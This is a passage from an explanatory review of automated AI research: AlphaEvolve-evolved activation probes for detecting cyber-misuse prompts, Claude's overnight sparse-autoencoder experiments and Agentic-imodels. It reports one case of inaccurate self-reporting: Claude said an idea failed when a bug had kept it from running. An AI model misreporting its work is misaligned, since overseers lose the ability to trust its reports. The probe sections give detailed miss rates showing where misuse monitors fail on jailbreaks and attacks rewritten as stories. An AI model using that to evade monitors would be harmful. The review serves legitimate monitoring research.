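2. For each head, it computes a value for the token and multiplies it by a gate, softplus(a) = ln(1 + eᵃ), where a is another number computed from the same token. The gate is always positive, so it can shrink or enlarge a value but cannot change its sign. A value of 4 becomes about 2.8 when a is 0, and about 0.2 when a is −3.
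3. For each head, it takes both the highest value in the prompt and the lowest value with its sign reversed. Kramár and colleagues call this "bipolar" pooling.
4. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get the output.

AlphaEvolve also changed how the probe learns, by adding two penalties to the usual measure of classification error:

λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ ‖PᵀP − I‖²

The first term pushes individual weights towards zero, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. In the second term, P holds the directions the heads use to compute their values, and I is the identity matrix. This term is smallest when the directions are at right angles, which discourages redundancy between the heads.

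In a plain MultiMax probe, adding tokens to a prompt can raise the output but never lower it. In both evolved designs, a learned weight can be negative, so a reassuring token can count against an alarming one, which may explain part of their success. They raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than plain MultiMax, with rates of 1.11% for the early design and 1.72% for the late one. The early design did slightly better even though it has no gates or two-sided pooling. Kramár and colleagues do not report results from removing one part at a time, so it is unclear which changes matter.

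The score measured detection accuracy but not how easy a probe is to understand. A linear probe picks out one direction in the activations, which a researcher can study. The late design has gates, heads and two kinds of extreme value, so finding out what it has learned about cyberattacks would take some work.

### How the evolved probes performed

For the final comparison, Kramár and colleagues retrained both evolved designs on the same examples as their other probes. They trained every design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on validation data. Their overall test error is a weighted average, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

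| | Attention probe (seed program) | Early evolved probe | Late evolved probe | Hand-made window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 | 2.64 |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.0 | 1.11 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| False alarms: short cybersecurity questions | 10.07 | 8.05 | 5.37 | 6.71 |
| Missed: short attacks | 9.98 | 9.28 | 9.74 | 8.58 |
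| Missed: long attacks | 87.88 | 7.79 | 4.76 | 3.03 |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 35.91 | 33.20 | 32.05 | 26.25 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 2.40 | 42.28 | 11.28 | 2.41 |

(Applying the weights directly to the published error rates gives higher totals, such as 7.3% for the attention probe. The overall figure may count several sets of ordinary prompts separately. The four probes come out in the same order either way.)

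Most of the gain comes from long attacks. The late evolved probe missed 4.76% of them, compared with 87.88% for the attention probe, while its results on short attacks were nearly the same as the attention probe's. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If so, the late evolved probe missed 11 and the hand-made probe missed 7, a difference too small to show which is better.

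The evolved probes did worse than the attention probe on jailbreaks. The attention probe missed 2.40% of known jailbreaks, the early evolved probe 42.28% and the late one 11.28%. This gap seems to come from the designs themselves, not just from stricter thresholds. The evolved probes did raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, which could be a sign of stricter thresholds. But Kramár and colleagues also give results for a stricter set of thresholds, at which the attention probe and the late evolved probe had almost the same rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts (0.08% and 0.05%). At those thresholds, the attention probe missed 1.65% of jailbreaks and the evolved probe 47.28%. Jailbreaks did not count towards the search score, so AlphaEvolve was not selecting for designs that kept the attention probe's strength against them.

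This loss was avoidable, because the hand-made probe handles long attacks about as well and misses only 2.41% of jailbreaks. But the late evolved probe did better on one test outside the score. It missed 27.61% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, compared with 43.39% for the attention probe and 42.46% for the hand-made one.

To account for chance differences between training runs, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 runs of each design, picked the run with the best validation result and compared the test errors. The late evolved probe beat the attention probe, AlphaEvolve's seed program, in more than 96% of these comparisons. The researchers' hand-made probe beat the late evolved probe in 51%, so those two designs performed about equally well.

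The improvement over the seed program also depends on how much a missed attack counts. An earlier version of the overall error gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that version, the attention probe had an error of 0.94%, the late evolved probe 0.96% and the hand-made probe 0.88%. The team sensibly dropped it because it led to thresholds that let too many attacks through. But a company that cared even more about false alarms would have gained nothing from the search.

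Kramár and colleagues also tried the designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, using Gemma-2 9B. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher output than a random negative one. The median was 0.9833 for the late evolved design and 0.9834 for the attention probe. They cite the strong result as a sign that using long prompts in the search score did not seriously contaminate their findings. This is weak evidence, because the training and test examples in these datasets are alike and so do not test how the probes handle much longer prompts. The nearly equal medians do show that the evolved design has no general advantage over the attention probe.

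An attention probe trained on long prompts had an overall error of 2.38%, slightly lower than any of the four in the table. Training on long prompts takes 22 times as much computing time per run, but AlphaEvolve had to train about 2,500 candidates, so the search probably didn't save computing time if the goal was one good probe. The search makes more sense if a team can reuse the design for many probes, such as one for each kind of misuse.

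The team used its hand-made probe in further experiments. In one, they sent the prompts for which the probe's output was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

### What it took to run the search

Kramár and colleagues estimate that, during the run, the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. The improvement was smaller in the final comparison, where the overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a reduction of 28%. The two figures are based on different error weights and training data, but the researchers agree that the evolved programs improved less on the test than expected.

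They blame noise in the score. A probe's performance depends on its random starting weights, so a design can look better than its rivals because of a lucky training run. The researchers believe this explains a large improvement early in the search. Across 100 runs of each design, the attention probe had a median test error of 3.8% and a lowest of 1.8%, while the late evolved design had a median of 2.9% and a lowest of 1.7%. Luck made a bigger difference than the choice between these designs, although nobody can identify the luckiest run without looking at the test results.

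The team's remedy was to train each candidate several times before scoring it. To decide whether this was worth the extra computing time, they also simulated a simplified search, in which every new program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error. (How selection on noise works in general is a matter for a later section.)

Late in the run, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", which the researchers found hard to understand. They suspect the cause was one of their own prompts, which asked for an idea that nobody else would think of and added, "Make it crazy with a capital C". The request may have helped the search try more varied programs, but it also made them harder for people to follow. The comments seem to have been stranger than the code, since the published pseudocode for the best program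 consists of familiar components.

The search also required a lot of human work. The researchers would build a test environment, run a small search in it and check the results on measures that were not part of the score. When those measures lagged behind the score, they looked for the reason and repaired the environment. They then started a larger search, which often exposed new computing bottlenecks. Saving Gemini's activations to disk helped, because the researchers could then test new probes without running Gemini again. This is practical for these probes, which read a single layer of the network, but takes far more storage for probes that read many layers.

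Kramár and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, with several runs of increasing size and an environment that can withstand heavy optimisation. They also advise tracking measures that the search does not optimise. The jailbreak results support that advice, since the search score alone did not reveal the problem. Kramár and colleagues consider automated search promising for safety problems that researchers can express as improving one or a few numbers.

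### Later probes

Other researchers have since tested the idea behind MultiMax, though not the late evolved design. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, hid personal information in documents of about 2,000 tokens and trained probes on an open Qwen model to detect it. A probe that averaged activations over the whole document was right 72% of the time, while MultiMax was right on all 100 test documents. This supports the dilution argument with a different model and task, and much shorter texts.

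Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts and then tested them on another safety dataset. MultiMax's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while their own method, which reuses a small component that many language models have for drafting text quickly, stayed at about 79%. The datasets differed in subject matter and style rather than length, and taking a maximum offers no particular protection against that.

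Maxima also did well in a study of software vulnerabilities, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026). The study compared an average, the last token, a maximum and a maximum over sliding windows for each of five language models. For every model, the best setting used one of the two kinds of maximum.

The closest successor to the Gemini probes handles long inputs differently. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe at the AI company Reflection AI for long sessions in which a model writes code and uses tools. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the session at every token. At locating harmful passages, it scored 0.884 and a probe with attention pooling scored 0.786, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On isolated requests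 the two were about equal, at 0.867 and 0.873, so attention pooling seems to have trouble mainly with long sessions. An average over everything so far changes slowly when a harmful passage begins or ends.

Alfano and colleagues list the Gemini team's hand-designed window probe among earlier designs but do not mention the evolved one. They chose six architectures by hand and tuned them by trying 648 combinations of settings. A search like this can find the best layer or learning rate for a design, but it can replace an average with a maximum only if a person has already included both as options. AlphaEvolve made that replacement by editing the code. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to outside organisations.

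## Claude's changes to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are harder to score than probes because nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model. David Chanin, a researcher at University College London, avoided this problem by training autoencoders on artificial activations made from known parts. In March 2026 he told Claude to improve the autoencoders' scores and left it running overnight. Chanin (2026) reports in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that the autoencoders matched a supervised classifier within two days, partly because of an idea from a 2010 paper he had never heard of. It is still unclear whether the changes help on real language models.

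### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations h into latents z, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation ĥ of the activations:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has its own row of W_enc, which measures how far the activations point in a certain direction. The function σ then sets most of these measurements to zero. Each latent has its own column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If a latent for river banks has the value 3, the decoder adds three times that direction. The two b terms are learned constants.

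In Chanin's autoencoders, σ is BatchTopK, a variant of the Top-k rule. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines BatchTopK as keeping the kB largest values across a batch of B inputs, rather than k latents for each input. An input that contains many concepts can therefore use more than k latents, and a simple one can use fewer. After training, a fixed threshold determines which latents to keep for single inputs.

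Limiting the number of active latents causes problems when concepts form a hierarchy. Every poodle is a dog, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by building the "dog" direction into its "poodle" latent. The "dog" latent then doesn't activate for poodles, and anyone who relies on it to detect dogs will miss poodles.

The Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, makes this shortcut less attractive. With 4,096 latents, for example, it must reconstruct the activations four times, using only the first 128 latents, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all of them. Training minimises the sum of the four errors:

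Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², for m = 128, 512, 2048 and 4096

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, so they tend to learn common, general concepts such as "dog", and they have to cover poodles even if a later latent is specific to poodles. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) found that this design reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than standard sparse autoencoders but is better at detecting concepts and at removing chosen concepts from a model.

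### A benchmark with known answers

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Here, a feature is a true direction that the autoencoder should find, and a latent is the autoencoder's estimate of one. The program makes each activation, a list of 768 numbers, in four steps.

1. It chooses which features are active. The most common have a probability of about 40% and the rarest about 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
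2. It draws a strength for each active feature, typically between 4 and 5.
3. It enforces a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.
4. It multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant.

An average activation contains 34 features. The autoencoder receives only their sum and has to recover the individual features. This is difficult because 16,384 feature directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. The autoencoders also have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real language model contains more concepts than any autoencoder can cover.

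Because the true features are known, the benchmark can compute two direct scores. For the F1 score, it matches each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and treats the latent's activity as a prediction that the feature is present. Precision P is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. It is 1 if every latent points in exactly the same direction as its paired feature.

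The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was a Matryoshka autoencoder, with an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Supervised probes, which learn from the correct answers, reached an F1 of 0.974. For most designs, scores from five training runs with different random starts varied too little to see on the published graphs.

The benchmark assumes that every concept is a direction in the activations, which may not be true of all concepts in a real model. In the conference version of *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". Designs that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to work on a real model, and even those that succeed may not.

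### The overnight loop

Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and repeatedly gave it the same short prompt to follow the instructions in TASK.md, a setup programmers call a Ralph Wiggum loop. Each round was a "research sprint" in which Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Chanin told Claude to look at related fields before each sprint, and occasionally steered it by adding ideas to the task file or removing them.

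By the first morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day it reached 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. An autoencoder with so few latents cannot reach an MCC of 1. When Chanin trained a decoder of the same size on the true feature activations, it reached only about 0.87. Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between 0.78 and that score.

Karpathy's loop keeps or discards each edit by a fixed rule. Claude had more freedom to interpret its results, and it was sometimes too confident. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea did not work. It found the mistake and repeated the sprint only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. This kind of error is easy to miss because a good idea that never ran produces the same score as a bad one. Chanin noticed this error by reading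 the report, but nobody would read every report from a larger search.

Claude also tended to build on the first things that worked. Chanin had to push it towards different ideas and suspects that seeing its own earlier reports narrowed its thinking.

### The five changes and where they came from

| Change | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lower k gradually | Allows more active latents early in training, then reduces k steadily to its target | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
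| Separate the inner levels | Stops the middle Matryoshka levels from influencing the latents of smaller levels | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin hinted at |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the encoder's first reading once before decoding | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Tilted loss | Gives more weight to inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort latents by frequency | Assigns latents to Matryoshka levels by how often they are active | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

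In a normal Matryoshka autoencoder, all four reconstructions affect the training of the first 128 latents. After Claude separated the levels, the reconstructions from 512 and 2,048 latents no longer affected the first 128, but the full reconstruction still did.

If latent 3,000 in a normal Matryoshka autoencoder learns a very common concept, training pushes it to unlearn the concept so that an earlier latent can take over. Sorting the latents by frequency avoids this by moving latent 3,000 to an inner level, where it keeps what it has learned. Latents that are never active move to the outermost level, which helps bring them back into use.

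The tilted loss replaces the average of the individual losses ℓᵢ with

(1/t) ln( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·ℓᵢ) )

where N is the number of inputs and t controls the tilt. Claude used a t of about 0.002. At that value, an input whose loss is 200 higher than another's has about 1.5 times as much influence on training. The paper where Claude found this formula did not propose it as a general way to improve autoencoders. Chanin calls the gain very minor.

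Claude thus thought of two of the five changes, and of those only the LISTA encoder made much difference. Chanin credits it with a few percentage points of the nine-point gain in F1. The post does not divide up the rest, but a good part of it probably came from ideas Chanin already had. A commenter on the post pointed out that Llama Scope, an earlier collection of autoencoders, had already lowered k.

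### The LISTA encoder

Mathematicians studied the encoder's task long before language models existed, under the name of sparse coding. Leave out the constants and write D for the decoder matrix W_dec. The task is to find a z with few active entries that makes the error ½‖h − Dz‖² small. The gradient of this error with respect to z is −Dᵀ(h − Dz), so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it:

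z ← z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz)

Here η is the step size. The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, and multiplying it by Dᵀ gives how much of that error lies along each latent's direction. The update lowers latents whose directions are too strong in the reconstruction and raises those whose directions are too weak.

A classical method called ISTA (the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm) repeats this step many times, shrinking the values towards zero after each step so that small ones become zero. The 2010 paper that Claude found introduced LISTA (learned ISTA), a neural network trained to approximate ISTA's answer in a few steps.

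A standard sparse autoencoder already takes one such step. Starting from z = 0 with η = 1, the formula gives Dᵀh, and the encoder first computes W_enc h, which has the same form. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) confirms that a standard sparse autoencoder has the structure of single-layer LISTA. Claude added one correction to the standard autoencoder.

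1. Take the ordinary reading p = W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc and select the largest values, which gives z.
2. Reconstruct the input from z and compute the error r = h − b_dec − W_dec z.
3. Adjust the reading to p + 0.3·W_enc r.
4. Select the largest values again and pass them to the decoder.

Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Both concepts are present with a strength of 1, so the input is (1.8, 0.6). The encoder computes 1.8 for the first latent and 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8 for the second. Both values are too high because the directions overlap, so each value includes part of the other concept's strength.

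The reconstruction from these values is (3.24, 1.08), and the error is (−1.44, −0.48). The error along either direction is −1.44, so the correction is 0.3 × −1.44 = −0.432, and both latents fall to 1.368. Repeating the step would give 1.169 and then 1.078, approaching the true value of 1. A step size of 1 would overshoot and lower both latents to 0.36.

If there were only two latents, a trained encoder could avoid the problem by using slightly different directions from the decoder's, but no choice of directions removes all the overlaps among 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions.

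More accurate values do not raise F1 by themselves, since F1 depends only on which latents are active. But the correction can also change which latents are selected. For example, an autoencoder with three latents that may keep only two might receive the input (2, 0, 1.5), which contains concepts A and C but not B.

| Latent | Direction | True value | First reading | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
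| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.95 |

The ordinary encoder keeps A and B, so it includes B, which is absent, and misses C, which is present. After the correction, C and A have the highest values, so the encoder selects the right concepts, although their values are less accurate than before.

Making the encoder more flexible, with more than three corrections, a learned step size or a separate encoder matrix for each step, improved the autoencoder's reconstructions but worsened its match with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already seen this in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is left of the input. These autoencoders had the best reconstructions of any design they tested, but poor F1 and MCC. When the researchers increased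 the overlap between features, the reconstructions improved further while the match with the true features got worse. A flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps to reconstruct an input from the wrong latents. If Chanin had asked Claude to improve reconstruction, the loop would probably have moved towards such encoders.

Extra corrections might also fail for a more mundane reason, a bug in the code in Chanin's post. Each round subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous round's error instead of from the input. This doesn't affect a single correction, but in the two-latent example a second correction would reduce both values to about 0.2 instead of 1.17. Chanin presents the code as a simplified version, so the program Claude ran may not have had this bug.

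### A parallel run with a different answer

Bart Bussmann, the lead author of the Matryoshka paper, commented that a team of Claude agents had worked on the same benchmark two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989. Their method, leave-one-out refinement, checks every active latent after the ordinary encoder has finished. It computes

sᵢ = dᵢ·r + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

where dᵢ is the latent's direction, zᵢ its value and r the reconstruction error. Without latent i, the error would be r + zᵢdᵢ, and sᵢ measures how much of that error would lie along dᵢ. If sᵢ is large, the reconstruction needs the latent. If it is close to zero, the other latents already cover that direction, and the method switches the latent off.

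In the three-latent example, suppose the ordinary encoder keeps all three latents. A scores 0.72, C scores 1.5 and B, the false one, scores exactly 0. On the benchmark, the method removed about a third of the active latents. It works on an autoencoder that is already trained, so it can be tested without training a new one. It does not change the decoder, so it cannot improve the match with the true directions.

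Bussmann's result is higher than the probes' F1 of 0.97, which Chanin had described as a ceiling. Each of those probes detects one feature from a single weighted sum of the activations. Leave-one-out refinement and the LISTA encoder also use information about which other latents are active, so they can discount a reading that another concept explains. Two separate runs found ways to refine the encoder's first estimate, which suggests that this estimate is a real weakness of sparse autoencoders, at least on this benchmark.

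### Arthur Conmy's objections

Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the Gemini probe study, raised two objections in the comments. One was that Claude had tuned its designs on the same test used for the final score, whereas the probe study reported its main results on separate test data. Because agents can try far more ideas than people, Conmy suspected that many reported gains from automated research were noise. Chanin agreed that the experiment's results probably included a lot of noise, and advised against assuming that the changes would help on real language models. But Chanin thought the approach was worthwhile even if 90% of the results were noise, as long as the other 10% were insightful.

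Both may be overestimating the role of noise. Scores on SynthSAEBench barely vary between training runs, so chance could explain a tiny gain like the one from the tilted loss, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.88 to 0.97. The greater risk is that Claude fitted its designs to the particular hierarchy, overlaps and frequencies of one synthetic data generator. Testing on new data from the same generator would not reveal this. Another commenter suggested testing the designs on versions of the benchmark with different settings, and Chanin, who had the same suspicion, planned to build a set of them.

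Conmy also objected that ideas like Claude's were already "in the water supply" in 2024. He pointed to earlier work that suggested replacing an autoencoder's encoder with a sparse coding algorithm after training, and used FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA. Chanin replied that this work deserved another look, and found it strange that nothing from classical sparse coding had beaten sparse autoencoders. The post had already conceded that the LISTA idea would probably be obvious to someone who knew both fields. The objection counts against the idea's originality more than its usefulness. Claude also departed from the earlier proposal by training the correction and the decoder together.

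### Attempts on real language models

Chanin tried to confirm the gains on real language models with *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for autoencoders. The tests are indirect because real models come with no list of true features. One of the tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR), trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then switches off the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Another, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), switches off the latents most important for recognising one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

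The LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at a step size of 0.3. With smaller steps, Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. Some changes raised the TPP score while lowering the SCR score. Chanin was almost certain that sorting latents by frequency helps, but could not prove it. A proper test of one change needs several training runs at several levels of sparsity, which can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing time.

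Chanin does not explain why the encoder broke, but one possibility is that the correction overshoots. If ten active latents overlapped as strongly as the two in the example above, each would start at 8.2 instead of 1, and the correction would change it to −9.5. Smaller steps would avoid this but would correct less.

Two months later, Chanin (2026) tested the reliability of the benchmarks themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

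| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts from five latents (sae-probes) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Describing latents in words (autointerp) | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, switching off 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, switching off 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents is so noisy that a single comparison could separate two autoencoders only if one scored almost twice as high as the other. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores also fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data, SCR scored a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. The conflicting SCR and TPP results from March are therefore weak evidence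 for or against Claude's changes.

Better tests would be of limited help. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each, with the variants differing in one setting. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of the latents, sae-probes, gave a score of 0.881 both before and after Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so it tests only the encoder. Most of Claude's changes also adjust a Matryoshka autoencoder and would be about as hard to tell apart.

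The closest later experiment on real models comes from the company Sakana AI. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a Top-k autoencoder for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The main goal was better reconstruction with the same number of active latents. The researchers ran the task with 14 combinations of model and agent software, and the paper describes the run whose report an AI reviewer scored highest.

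In that run, Claude Opus 5 also rebuilt the encoder. Its version makes two passes over what is still missing from the reconstruction and then four learned refinement steps, whereas the encoder in Chanin's experiment makes one correction. Reconstruction error on held-out data fell by 28.8% to 53.8%, but training took about 40 times as long, and a measure based on perturbing particular features got worse. Lange and colleagues say the better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability. Their caution is sensible, because an overfitted encoder on SynthSAEBench also had better reconstruction and worse features. But the measure that got worse may be TPP, in which case its decline means little.

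## Evolving regression models for a machine reader

Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for studying networks that nobody can read. Singh and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, used a search loop to produce models that don't need such tools. Their system, Agentic-imodels, evolves regression models, which predict a number from a row of inputs. The models should predict well and print a description of themselves that a language model can use to answer questions about them.

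Agents now do much of the reading that people used to do, so Singh and colleagues needed an automatic measure of readability that works for any kind of model. They chose simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's behavior from its description. The idea comes from research on human readers.

### Simulatability in studies of people

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers meant several different things when they called a model interpretable. One strict meaning was that a person could use the inputs and the model's parameters to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. No family of models always meets this standard, and a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

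In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and proposed ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what must change to produce a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted measures that involve no people, such as the size of a decision tree, but considered them most appropriate after human experiments had validated that type of model.

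Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,000 people. Each participant worked through three small models by hand, with a worksheet for the arithmetic, and gave a yes-or-no answer. The input then changed slightly and the participant answered again. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

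| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model that gives yes or no) | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network with three hidden units | 60% | 54% |

Researchers later used language models as the reader, as in OpenAI's 2023 neuron-labelling work. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested language models' explanations of their own answers but still defined simulatability by what a human would infer. *ConSim* (2025) replaced the human with a language model to compare explanations of text classifiers. These projects used the reader to evaluate explanations, while Agentic-imodels also uses the reader's answers to guide a search for new models.

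### The class and its two scores

The agent may change only one file, which contains a Python class, a bundle of data and functions. Its three main functions are `fit`, which learns from a table of examples; `predict`, which computes an output for new inputs; and `__str__`, which returns the text shown when someone prints the fitted model. All three follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, so data analysts can use the evolved class like any other scikit-learn model.

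This arrangement lets the agent improve the description separately from the model. Python does not require the text from `__str__` to match what `predict` computes, and some of the evolved models print only an approximation of it.

The first score measures prediction on 65 public datasets. For each one, the loop fits the model to 80% of the rows and computes the root mean squared error on the rest:

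RMSE = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

Here n is the number of test rows, yᵢ the true value and ŷᵢ the prediction. A few noisy datasets could dominate an average of these errors, so Singh and colleagues rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks:

R(m) = (1/65) Σ_d r_d(m) / N

where r_d(m) is the position of model m on dataset d and N is the number of models in the comparison. Lower is better, and a model with a score of 0.2 places on average about a fifth of the way down the list.

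Ranks don't show how much models differ, and they depend on which other models are compared. If an agent produces 20 near-copies of a good model, every model slightly worse than them drops 20 places. The datasets are also small, with at most 1,000 rows and 50 inputs after sampling, and they overlap. One dataset about computer activity seems to appear three times under different names.

The second score, agent interpretability, is the share of questions about a fitted model that a language model answers correctly from the printed text alone. Most runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the reader.

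Existing models did well on either prediction or interpretability, but not both. TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to handle tables, had a prediction rank of 0.16 but an interpretability score of only 0.17. Ordinary linear regression had the highest interpretability score of the 16 existing models, 0.69, but the most readable models had prediction ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. The agent had to find models that did well on both.

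### Two hundred questions

Each test follows the same procedure.

1. A program generates artificial data from a known rule, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise.
2. It fits the model to the data and prints it.
3. The reader receives the printed text and one question about the model.
4. The program compares the reader's response with the correct answer, allowing a small numerical error, and records a pass or a fail.

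Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests in six categories. The agent works with 43 of them, called the development set, during the search. The other 157 are held out to test whether the descriptions also help with new questions.

| Category | What the reader has to do | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Say which inputs matter, rank them, or give the direction of an effect | 6 | 26 |
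| Point simulation | Predict the output for particular inputs | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Work out how the output changes when an input changes | 6 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Find the input value that produces a target output | 2 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | Answer questions about the model as a whole, such as whether ten operations are enough to compute it | 2 | 26 |
| Complex function simulation | Predict outputs when the data contain thresholds, curves or interactions between inputs | 10 | 27 |

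The paper describes the split as random, but a random split would be very unlikely to divide the held-out tests so evenly across categories and leave the development tests so uneven. The two simulation categories make up 63% of the development tests (27 of 43) but only 34% of the held-out tests, so during the search an agent gains far more by making its model's outputs easier to calculate than by making target values easier to find.

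### The same equation read forwards and backwards

Take again the linear model fitted to the rule above:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

A point simulation question asks for the output when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97.

A counterfactual question asks which value of x₀ gives an output of 8.50 when the other inputs are 0. The reader now has to solve 2.98x₀ + 0.01 = 8.50, which gives x₀ = 8.49 / 2.98, or about 2.85. (A figure caption in the paper gives 2.18, but the equation yields about 6.51 for that value. The slip is probably only in the caption, since a program computes the answers for the tests.)

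The equation contains all the information needed for both questions, which is the same for each. The reader can answer the first by working through the equation as printed, but the second requires rearranging it and dividing by an awkward number. In the paper's illustration, the reader answers the first correctly and fails the second. This gap depends on the form of the description. A small decision tree shows its possible outputs at the ends of its branches, so a reader can find the target value and trace its branch back to the inputs. A long table of corrections makes the search harder, and several inputs may give the same output.

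Across all the models in the nine main runs, the reader passed the basic prediction test 90% of the time and the basic counterfactual test 25% of the time. The gap is much smaller on the held-out tests, where the published pass rates average about 52% for point simulation and 47% for counterfactual reasoning. Working backwards is thus only one source of difficulty. For example, the reader passed only 26% of held-out prediction tests in which the rule included a constant term.

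People find some questions of this kind harder too. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants applied sets of rules to the preferences and symptoms of imaginary aliens. They were slower and less accurate when judging whether a changed input would alter the result than when working out a result. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, counterfactual questions took people nearly two minutes on average, while simulation took about one. The paper suggests that participants had to run several simulations in a row. Both counterfactual tasks require more than one pass through the model, though neither exactly matches solving an equation for x₀.

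### Running the loop

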